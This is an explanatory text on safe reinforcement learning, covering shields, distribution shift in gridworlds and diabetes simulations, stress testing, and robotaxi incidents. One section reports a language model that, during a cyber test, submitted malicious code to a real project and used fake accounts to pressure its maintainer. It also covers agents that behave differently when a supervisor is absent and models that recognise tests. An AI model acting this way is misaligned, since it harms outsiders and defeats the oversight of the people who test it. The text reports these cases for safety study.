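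The filters have the same problem. If the wet floor is as slippery as the waxed one in the earlier examples, a cart 3 metres from the stairs and moving at 2 metres per second can no longer stop in time. The barrier function still gives a margin of 2 metres and lets the cart hold its speed. The predictive filter keeps finding stopping plans that would work only on a dry floor. This filter brakes only when the cart is 1 metre from the stairs, and the cart goes over the top step at about 1.7 metres per second.

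Even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They add a relaxed planning problem that always has a solution, because it allows some violation of the limits while it steers the system back to where the ordinary filter works. This would help a cart that has drifted slightly too close to a wall, but not one that is sliding down the stairs.

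*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for a model the main downside of shielding, but argues that building one is worth the effort. The insulin-dosing shield covered in the next section also depends on its model of the patient. Much recent research tries to reduce this dependence.

### Allowing for a range of probabilities

Engineers who are unsure of a probability can plan for the worst value in a plausible range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to continuous systems. Its filter allows an action only if a backup policy would remain safe under the worst model within the error bars of a learned one. If the true system is among the models within those error bars, it stays safe with high probability for a limited number of steps. The guarantee is limited in time because unbounded random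 disturbances will eventually push any system out of a bounded safe region.

Robust shields apply the same idea to MDPs. They replace each transition probability with an interval and calculate the risk of an action from the worst values:

$$Q(s,a)=\max_{P\,\in\,\text{intervals}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The width of the intervals depends on the amount of data and the statistical formula. Suppose the cart has slipped on 10 of 1,000 slow moves. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which with 95 percent confidence gives an interval of

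$$0.01\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 1{,}000}}\approx 0.01\pm 0.043$$

The slip probability could therefore be 0.053 and the risk 0.026, so the shield blocks slow moves. It would allow them only after about 18,000 moves with the same slip rate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval. With the same 1,000 moves, this interval gives a maximum slip probability of about 0.018 and a risk of 0.009, so the shield allows slow moves. In practice, both intervals would be wider, because all the intervals in a shield's model must be correct at once.

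Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from a fixed record of past behaviour. Every action the shield allows has a true risk below the threshold, with a chosen confidence (90 percent in their experiments), as long as the agent then acts as safely as possible. They assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible and that a safe enough action always exists. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man maze, the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield scored better than the average run without it. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In a grid world with holes in the ice, no agent with a small dataset reached the goal, but the shielded agents avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With large datasets, shielded agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones.

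Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of the agent ever breaking the rule stays below the limit, both during and after training. As in ProbShield, the agent divides a risk budget among the possible next states. The guarantee needs samples of every action in every state, and the experiments took between 10 and 20,000 of each from a simulator. With few samples, a shield that estimated probabilities by simple averages often exceeded the limit, while the robust shields, which used intervals instead, stayed within it but earned less reward. On one version of the Pac-Man task, the smallest datasets left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more data, the robust shields earned close to the reward of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety test covered only 15 episodes, too few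 to confirm a limit of a few percent, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

No amount of data can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineers know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, the guarantee does not cover transitions rarer than that minimum.

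Robust shields do not solve the wet-floor problem either, because their intervals account for having too little data but not for data collected on a different floor. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the dry floor runs from about 0.005 to 0.018, which does not include the wet floor's 0.1, and more dry-floor data would only narrow it. Engineers could extend the interval to 0.1 by hand, but the shield would then block slow moves on every floor, and the cart would stay parked.

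### Learning the probabilities under the shield

A shield can also update its model while the agent learns. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible transitions but no data on their probabilities. It counts how often each transition occurs as the agent acts, and recalculates the probability intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

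At first, nearly every action looks too risky, so the agent may never try the actions that would show the shield to be too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let random exploratory actions, 5 percent of the total, bypass the shield. When they made these actions obey the shield too, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and on two of the five tasks it missed better ones. But letting actions bypass the shield means the method cannot guarantee safety during training. Their default intervals also lack a statistical guarantee.

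The shield nevertheless made a large difference on some tasks. In one, the agent earns reward for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, it earned 30.4 on average, but 99.2 percent of the finished policy's episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and 4.5 percent were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.3 and about 4 percent were unsafe, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. The result also depends on how far ahead the adaptive shield calculates the risk.

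| Steps ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

Caution about unfamiliar states can also make an agent less safe. In an aircraft collision task, about 8 percent of the finished policy's episodes were unsafe, although the threshold for each action was 5 percent. The agent had found an imperfect route early and gathered plenty of data about it. The intervals there were therefore narrow, which made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

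Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change, so their adaptive shield could react too slowly to a wet floor. Suppose the cart has made 10,000 slow moves on a dry floor and slipped 100 times. The floor then gets wet, and the cart slips on 10 of the next 100 moves. The average slip rate over all the data rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so a shield that used this average would still allow slow moves. The average would reach 2 percent, where the risk reaches the threshold, only after 1,250 moves on the wet floor. By then, the cart would have fallen about 62 times. Discarding old data would speed this up, but the shield would still be learning from falls. Brorholt and colleagues mention other shields that do adapt to changing conditions, but those need the equations that govern the change.

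### Shields for learners without a model

Some methods train a second network or table, called a safety critic, to estimate the risk of each action directly, without the list of transitions. Their safety guarantees depend on the critic's accuracy.

Goodall and Belardinelli compare three levels of knowledge. If the engineers know the exact probabilities, RECREG keeps the total risk within the limit from the first step. If the program estimates the probabilities, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the required number of tries is

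$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\times\lvert S\rvert$$

where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε the tolerated error in the risk and |S| the number of states. For 100 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this comes to 10 billion tries of each action in each state. Without any model, the proof shows only that the critic becomes correct as experience grows without limit, so it does not cover the early episodes. The experiments went much better than these theoretical figures suggest. In small environments, agents with learned models or critics met the safety target in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger ones.

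Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, limit the average cost. Their agent has a cost budget, and the shield mixes its chosen action with the safest known one until the expected cost fits the budget. Suppose the cart has a budget of 0.02 and wants to move fast, with an expected cost of 0.05, while parking costs nothing. The shield lets it move fast with probability 0.4 and makes it park otherwise. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost during training and afterwards is at most

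$$d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where d is the budget and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the limit and an error of 0.1 adds 20. In practice nobody knows Δ, because measuring it requires the true costs that the critic is trying to estimate. The limit also applies to an average, so it can still permit rare serious accidents. The proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy holds only if chance plays no part in the environment.

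The method was tested on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with cost limits of 5 or 10 and three training runs each. Its average cost was usually within the limit, even early in training, while most of the other methods exceeded it. The effect on reward varied. The agent earned more reward than CPO on a running task with the simulated half-cheetah, but less on the Point goal task, where CPO exceeded the cost limit.

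In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate how likely an agent is to safely complete a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction. The critic learns from a set of logical rules that rate the immediate safety of each step. In a simulated city, an agent that learned its critic during training had 87 percent fewer violations than one that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield, and 83 percent fewer than one with an adjustable penalty. An agent whose critic was trained beforehand had almost no violations. The agent also learned to reach its goal by the best route, so the shield caused no lasting loss of reward in these tests.

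This shield multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely without blocking them outright. That works well when a manoeuvre is almost certain to end badly, such as driving towards pedestrians in the simulated city, but it has little effect on smaller risks. If the cart moved fast 90 percent of the time and slowly otherwise, and its chance of staying safe was 95 percent when moving fast and 99.5 percent when moving slowly, the shield would reduce the share of fast moves only to 89.6 percent. The experiments also assume correct rules and perfect sensors, so they do not test a cart that cannot detect a wet floor.

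## How trained agents fare in conditions they have not met

A shield built with data from dry floors lets a cart slide on a wet floor. To measure failures of this kind, researchers train an agent under one set of conditions, freeze its policy and test it under another.

### Lava that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced nine test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. One of them tests how an agent handles distribution shift, a change in conditions after training. The agent has to cross a narrow bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal. It trains on a single map, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

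The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, trained two kinds of agent, A2C (an actor-critic method) and Rainbow (which estimates the value of each action), for a million steps each. Agents gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. On the test maps, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These averages overstate how well the agents did, because the researchers had already discarded the worst quarter of their training runs.

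At every step, the agents received the contents of every cell, including the lava. But because the map never changed during training, they could earn as much reward by memorizing the moves as by checking where the lava was.

This weakens Leike and colleagues' own suggestion that robustness problems tend to correct themselves because a more robust agent would collect more reward. That holds only if the agent meets the variation while it is still learning, but in the lava world the reward for checking came after learning had stopped.

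"AI Safety Gridworlds" describes two kinds of policy that would pass its lava test. One senses the lava and steers around it. The other keeps as far from the lava as the training map allows, so that a small change does no harm. Similarly, the hospital cart could measure the floor's grip before braking, or it could always brake early. Braking early works even when no sensor detects the change, but it slows every trip and covers only small changes.

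Jin and colleagues used this test as recently as 2025 to evaluate their predictive shield. Their agent observes only its own coordinates, so it cannot see that the lava has moved and depends entirely on the shield to avoid it.

### More training maps

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training on more maps would help agents on new ones. Their agents trained on up to 1,000 maps of five by five cells, each with one lava cell and one goal, and then had a single attempt at each new map. The agents already knew the danger of lava and only had to deal with it in a new place, which is close to the mildest novelty an agent can face. In the harder version, the agents saw only the cells around them and uncovered the map as they moved.

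Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching the lava counted as a catastrophe. When an agent failed to reach the goal on a new map, it often touched the lava instead of wandering until time ran out.

Two additions reduced catastrophes considerably. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, trained from different random starting weights, whose value estimates the program averages. On one test map, one of the nine would have stepped into the lava, but the average estimate was highest for a safe move. If each network chose a fatal move on 20 percent of new maps and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of nine would be wrong on only about 2 percent. Networks that train on the same maps share some of their mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

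The second addition was a classifier that learned from the agent's own catastrophes to block dangerous moves, much like the Blocker in the Atari experiments. With more than 100 training maps, an agent with the classifier solved fewer new maps than one without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms, which could end an attempt early because the program stopped when it found no acceptable move.

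Neither improvement is certain to carry over to harder tasks. In CoinRun, the jumping game in which the researchers also tested warnings of danger, they trained five agents on between 10 and 200 computer-generated levels. Combining the agents hardly changed how often they fell into lava. In CoinRun the agent jumps several steps before it lands, whereas in the gridworld the fatal move comes one step before the catastrophe.

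The ensemble was more useful for predicting falls than for preventing them. The warnings used the score

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

where μ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. Including the disagreement σ improved one-step predictions for agents trained on ten levels. It helped less for agents trained on 25, whose networks presumably had fewer unfamiliar situations to disagree about.

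The rules of movement are the same in all these maps. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a new starting position from a change in dynamics, such as when obstacles that stood still in training begin to move. A waxed floor and a patient whose body responds differently to a drug are also changes in dynamics.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

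Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined such a change with simulated diabetes patients. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, while people with type 2 make some but respond to it weakly. Glucose that is too high does damage over time, and glucose that is too low is immediately dangerous. The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

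The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient may reject. It observes glucose readings, past meals and the insulin still active in the patient's body, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the body absorbs and clears it.

The study covers eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods, which all try to keep average cost within a limit. Its nine patient groups combine three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) with three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without a pump). For each group, every algorithm trained on one patient in one-day episodes. The policies then treated nine other patients for seven days without further learning.

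The first two columns of figures give time in range without a shield. The last three give the change, in percentage points, when the researchers added one.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
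| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Time in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when seven of the eight algorithms were used on new patients. With CPO, time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to about 5.6. The safety targets in training were a time in range above 80 percent and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. These seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient but neither on the new patients.

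PCPO is the exception only because it never learned to treat anyone properly. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore evidence of robustness only if the agent performed well in training.

The seven competent algorithms had all fitted their doses to the one patient they trained on, and the choice among them mattered less than the change of patient. The best and worst of them differed by 6.6 points on the training patient and by only 3.6 points on new patients.

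Suppose an agent learns to dose insulin for a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. At a reading of 200, it learns to give 1.6 units, which brings glucose down to 120. In a new patient, whose glucose falls by 90 per unit, the same dose at the same reading brings glucose down to 56, well below the safe limit. The agent met its safety constraint in training, but only for the training patient's response to insulin.

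Training on a single patient is a severe test. The researchers chose it because data on individual patients is scarce, but a developer with a simulator could train on hundreds. They did not measure how quickly the gap would shrink with more training patients, so their figures are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it would be in a real product.

### A shield that adapts to the patient

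The shield in this study uses glucose readings, which show over hours and days how a new patient responds to insulin. The cart on the waxed floor, by contrast, may go over the edge before it has collected any evidence about the wax.

It relies on a network that predicts glucose. The network has learned several basic patterns of glucose change, and it mixes them differently for each patient. If G is the matrix of changes that each pattern predicts for past periods and y is what actually happened, the mixing weights are

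$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\;\lVert Gw-y\rVert^{2}+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^{2}$$

The first term favours weights that match the patient's record, and the second keeps the weights small so that a few odd readings do not distort them. The calculation is quick and needs no retraining. In forecasts of up to two hours, the average error was about 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 3.2 for a similar network that does not adapt to the patient.

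Before each decision, the shield takes the doses that the policy is most likely to choose, combines them with every possible meal size and predicts the result of each combination. If the predicted glucose goes too high, or falls below 80 mg/dL, the shield makes that combination less likely:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}$$

Here M is negative for a risky action and zero for one that passes. If the current reading is below 60, a fixed rule takes over, blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

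The threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for prediction errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most α, then an action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α over the forecast period. But the shield only discourages actions that fail the check. If the policy would choose a dangerous dose 90 percent of the time and M is −3, the shielded policy would still choose it about 31 percent of the time. The shield also skips the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it overreact, even though some of those readings are already too low.

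The shield helped in most cases. The largest gain was 14 points, for PPO-Lagrangian in type 2 patients with pumps. Averaged over the seven competent algorithms and the three kinds of treatment, the gain was about 6 points, compared with an average loss of about 10 points on new patients. For type 2 patients without pumps, the shield increased time in range with three algorithms but also made glucose levels swing more widely, which is a health risk in itself.

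A simpler shield often produced worse results than no shield. It is modelled on existing devices that suspend insulin when glucose is low, and it overrides the agent at fixed levels of glucose and active insulin. When glucose was high, it could trigger an insulin dose so large that glucose then fell too low. This triggered a recommendation to eat, and the meal raised glucose again. Such fixed rules do not account for how long a dose keeps working.

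The simple shield could still do better than the predictive shield when the policy was very poor, as with PCPO. The predictive shield only reweights what the policy proposes, so it can do little if nearly all the proposals are bad.

Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. The adaptation could make such an event more dangerous. If a patient eats without telling the system, glucose rises even though the patient has taken insulin. A program that fits its weights to past readings could then underestimate the patient's response to insulin, and the shield might allow too large a dose. The shield adapts to differences that appear in the patient's record, but a sudden event is not in the record yet. All the results come from simulated patients.

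### Searching for failures

If one patient in 50 has a dangerous reaction to a policy's doses, a test on nine patients chosen at random has only a 17 percent chance of including at least one such patient. Testers can instead use adversarial search, in which a program looks for the conditions under which the agent fails.

Suppose the hospital cart brakes for six time steps before the stairs. In each time step, its wheels have a 1 in 10 chance of slipping, and each slip adds 20 centimetres to the stopping distance. Without slips, the cart stops 1.1 metres from the stairs. Five slips leave it 10 centimetres short, but six take it over the edge. The chance of six slips is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

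The cart has a 99 percent chance of completing 10,000 random simulated trips without falling. By the rule of three, the testers would need about 3 million trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. Yet 50 hospitals with 50 carts each would have a fall about every ten days.

A directed search needs 22 simulated trips. The program first runs a trip with no slips and records how far from the stairs the cart stops. It then tries one slip at each of the six steps, keeps the slip that brings the cart closest to the stairs, and tries adding a second slip at each of the remaining five steps. It continues this way until there is a slip at every step, which takes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 more trips, and the cart falls on the last one.

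The search works because every slip brings the cart measurably closer to the edge, so the program can use near misses to choose what to try next. If a software fault made the cart accelerate only at a distance reading of exactly 2.37 metres, near misses would not help the program find it, and the search would do no better than chance.

An unrestricted search can also return failures that will never happen, such as a floor that turns to ice and back ten times a second. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in failure:

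$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Here x_t is the disturbance at step t and p is its probability in the simulator. Six slips score −13.8, while a brake failure with a probability of one in 100 million scores −18.4, so the method returns the slips. Testers often treat the search as a separate reinforcement learning task, in which a second agent chooses the disturbances. This agent receives a higher reward for likely disturbances and a large penalty if the first agent avoids failure.

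A fall within 22 directed trips does not show how often the cart would normally fall, and the one-in-a-million figure still depends on the simulator's slip probability. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, since it covers only the disturbances programmed into it. Leike and colleagues likewise say that their gridworlds can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

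### Generating scenarios for more training

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a directed method to improve an agent as well as assess it. They first train the agent normally. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image the agent receives into a short list of numbers and to turn such lists back into images.

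The program then collects 1,000 runs and marks each one as safe or unsafe. It uses these runs to fit two boundaries among the compressed states. The strict boundary encloses states from which the agent very probably stays safe, and the lenient one encloses a larger region. The agent's safety is in doubt for the states between them. The program generates more such states, identifies starting positions that tend to lead to them, and continues training from those positions.

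The runs also give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the agent breaks the safety rule. The table shows these bounds for a simulated four-legged robot and the pole-balancing task.

| Training | Four-legged robot | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Then more ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Then training with 20% random actions | 22–48% | 19–52% |
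| Then adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Then training from doubtful states | 9–18% | 10–15% |

Both methods that targeted weak points narrowed the bounds substantially, but extra random exploration did not narrow them. This supports directed search over waiting for rare states to occur. The resulting agents are still not safe by ordinary standards. Even the best pole-balancing agent breaks its rule at least one time in ten, according to its lower bound.

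The guarantee assumes that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. This assumption failed for the diabetes patients, though Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial". Their method is good at finding unfamiliar parts of the training environment, but its bounds do not apply to a different environment.

### A language model with an impossible task

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that operate computers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

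In the most severe result, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

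The testers did not expect this situation. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. This pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they thought models with safety training would not need that instruction.

The model may have had all the information it needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sampled run. When the summary also contained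 an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A detector of unfamiliar states would therefore not have been enough, because the relevant facts were already in Mythos 5's input and did not change its actions. The agents in the lava world also had the relevant facts in their input, but they lost the ability to do their task. Mythos 5's failure is more dangerous because it lost its restraint but kept its technical skill.

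Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the incident was partly a case of distribution shift, because an unsolvable task and an open internet connection put the model in conditions its safety training did not cover. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know enough about its training to settle this.

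Eight models were tested in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and four others in 0.3 to 8 percent. The other two never did. One of them, GPT-5.5, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might behave differently where an attack is easier.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to identify the scenario as a test of their alignment, and the researchers could not determine whether this explains the improvement. One of the 2017 gridworlds has a small version of this problem. In each episode, the agent can observe whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if one is. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

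## What a correct response to an unexpected event is

The lava world's designers wrote its rules, so they could say in advance which moves were right. When an event is truly unexpected, nobody has specified the right action. Testing an agent's response therefore requires a standard for "correct", and the obvious standards conflict.

### A sensible action that ends badly

Suppose the hospital cart's wheels start to slip on a floor it has never crossed. It pulls over to the wall, stops and calls a porter, as its designers intended. A nurse running round the corner to an emergency then trips over it and breaks a wrist. Suppose also that stopping injures someone in one of every 2,000 such alarms, while driving on injures someone in one of every 50.

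Stopping was the right response, even though its outcome was bad. Over 100,000 alarms, carts that stop would injure 50 people and carts that drive on would injure 2,000, so if the hospital reprogrammed its carts because of the nurse's accident, it would have 40 times as many injuries. Judging by outcome would also count reckless driving as correct 49 times out of 50. Outcomes are good evidence about a rule that applies to many cases, but an unexpected event may happen only once.

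Another standard is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm, given the information available at the time:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{harm}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a\right]$$

Here o₁ to o_t are the agent's observations so far. By this standard the stop was right. But the expectation has to come from some model, and the agent's own model gave the event little or no probability, so its estimate of the harm may be badly wrong. If we use that model anyway, a cart whose model contains no people does nothing wrong when it drives into someone. It makes more sense to ask what a good analyst could have concluded from the sensor readings. A cart without a microphone could not have detected the nurse's footsteps, so any fault lies with the designers who left the microphone out.

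We can also compare the agent with a competent person. A porter pushing the cart would probably have stopped too, but might have heard someone running and moved the cart away from the corner. By this standard, the agent was right to stop but stopped in the wrong place. The weakness of the comparison is that people have limits that machines don't share. A person takes perhaps a second to react, so the standard excuses a machine that takes just as long, even if it could react faster. The standard also can't be applied to jobs that no person could do, such as adjusting a drone's motors hundreds of times a second.

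### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

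Getting out of traffic after a collision is often sensible. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one subsystem detected collisions and chose between pulling over and staying still, depending on factors such as who was involved and where the impact was. The subsystem classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Cruise acknowledged that the car should have stayed where it was, and wrote a software update that would have kept it there.

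Cruise's cars and the Waymo cars discussed below combine learned components with procedures that engineers designed, so they are not purely reinforcement learning systems. The two cases still matter here because any agent that acts among people has to do something after an unexpected event, however it acquired its policy.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the timing from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. It had requested remote help but did not wait for it. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. If the car had waited about three seconds longer, a person would have been connected before it moved, but would still have needed time to understand the video.

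The pullover was the wrong response judged by its outcome. It might have been correct judged by the software's own classification, since the car was designed to pull over after a side impact. It was wrong judged by everything the sensors recorded, because one camera had captured the first collision and another showed the woman's lower legs throughout. Carrier Management (2024) adds that the car was already in the kerb lane, so there was little reason to move at all, but a location error had concealed this. The pullover was also wrong judged against a human driver. Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical report, concluded that "an alert and attentive human driver" would not have driven on without investigating.

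The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the initial impact. Immediate braking would have avoided her completely, but the technical report judged that a human driver could not have reacted that fast. The car's response is therefore excusable by the human standard, but not by the standard of what its sensors and brakes allowed. Koopman objects that the report keeps changing what it compares the car to: a highly proficient robot when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian because it predicts she will be out of the way, an immature robot when it loses track of her, and a human when it brakes late.

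Developers should choose the standard for a correct response before an event happens, because investigators who choose it afterwards can defend almost any response. For a machine on a public road, a reasonable standard is the best response that its sensor data supported in the time available, with a competent human's response as the minimum.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that it is quite foreseeable for a collision to throw a pedestrian into another lane, a scenario Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical". It is rare, however. Cruise estimated that its subsystem could be involved in a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing such a collision.

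But a general rule could have prevented the dragging without anyone foreseeing this particular collision. Koopman recommends that after a crash a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath it. That rule would also cover a cyclist, a child or a pedestrian whom no other car had hit first.

### What each response needs

The table lists five things an agent can do after an unexpected event. Each works only under certain conditions.

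| Response | What has to be true | A case where it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on cautiously | The usual policy is still roughly right, and going slower lowers the risk | Someone is underneath the car |
| Stop | The agent can reach a place where standing still is safe | An aircraft in flight |
| Switch to a fallback | The program selects the right fallback for the situation | Cruise's pullover |
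| Ask for help | A competent person answers in time, and waiting is safe | A cart two seconds from the stairs |
| Adapt | There is time to learn, and mistakes along the way do no lasting harm | A patient who has just had too much insulin |

Slowing down often helps more than it seems, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. On the waxed floor, slowing the cart from 2 metres per second to 1 cuts its stopping distance from 4 metres to 1. But the agent must slow down before it reaches the dangerous state, so it needs an early warning.

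Engineers of driverless cars call the stopped state at the end of an emergency manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal. A stable stop can still be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a different safe response. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that has descended so close to the ground that the disturbed airflow makes it hard to control. The safe response is to climb back to conditions it can handle. The agent has to keep acting competently when its policy is least reliable, so it may need a separate controller for the climb.

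Engineers can check a simple fallback manoeuvre more thoroughly than a whole driving policy, but the car must still choose when to use it. Cruise's car could have pulled over correctly on an empty road. Its error after the crash was choosing to pull over, a choice that depended on the same sensors and tracking that had just failed. A fallback that is acceptable under several diagnoses therefore protects better than one that depends on a correct diagnosis. After a collision, staying still is acceptable whether the impact was at the front or the side, at least until traffic or fire makes it dangerous.

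### The robotaxis that waited

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

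Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that remote staff give advice but do not take control of the car. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune had reported that Waymo operated hundreds in the city. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA says an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters were obstructed on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself.

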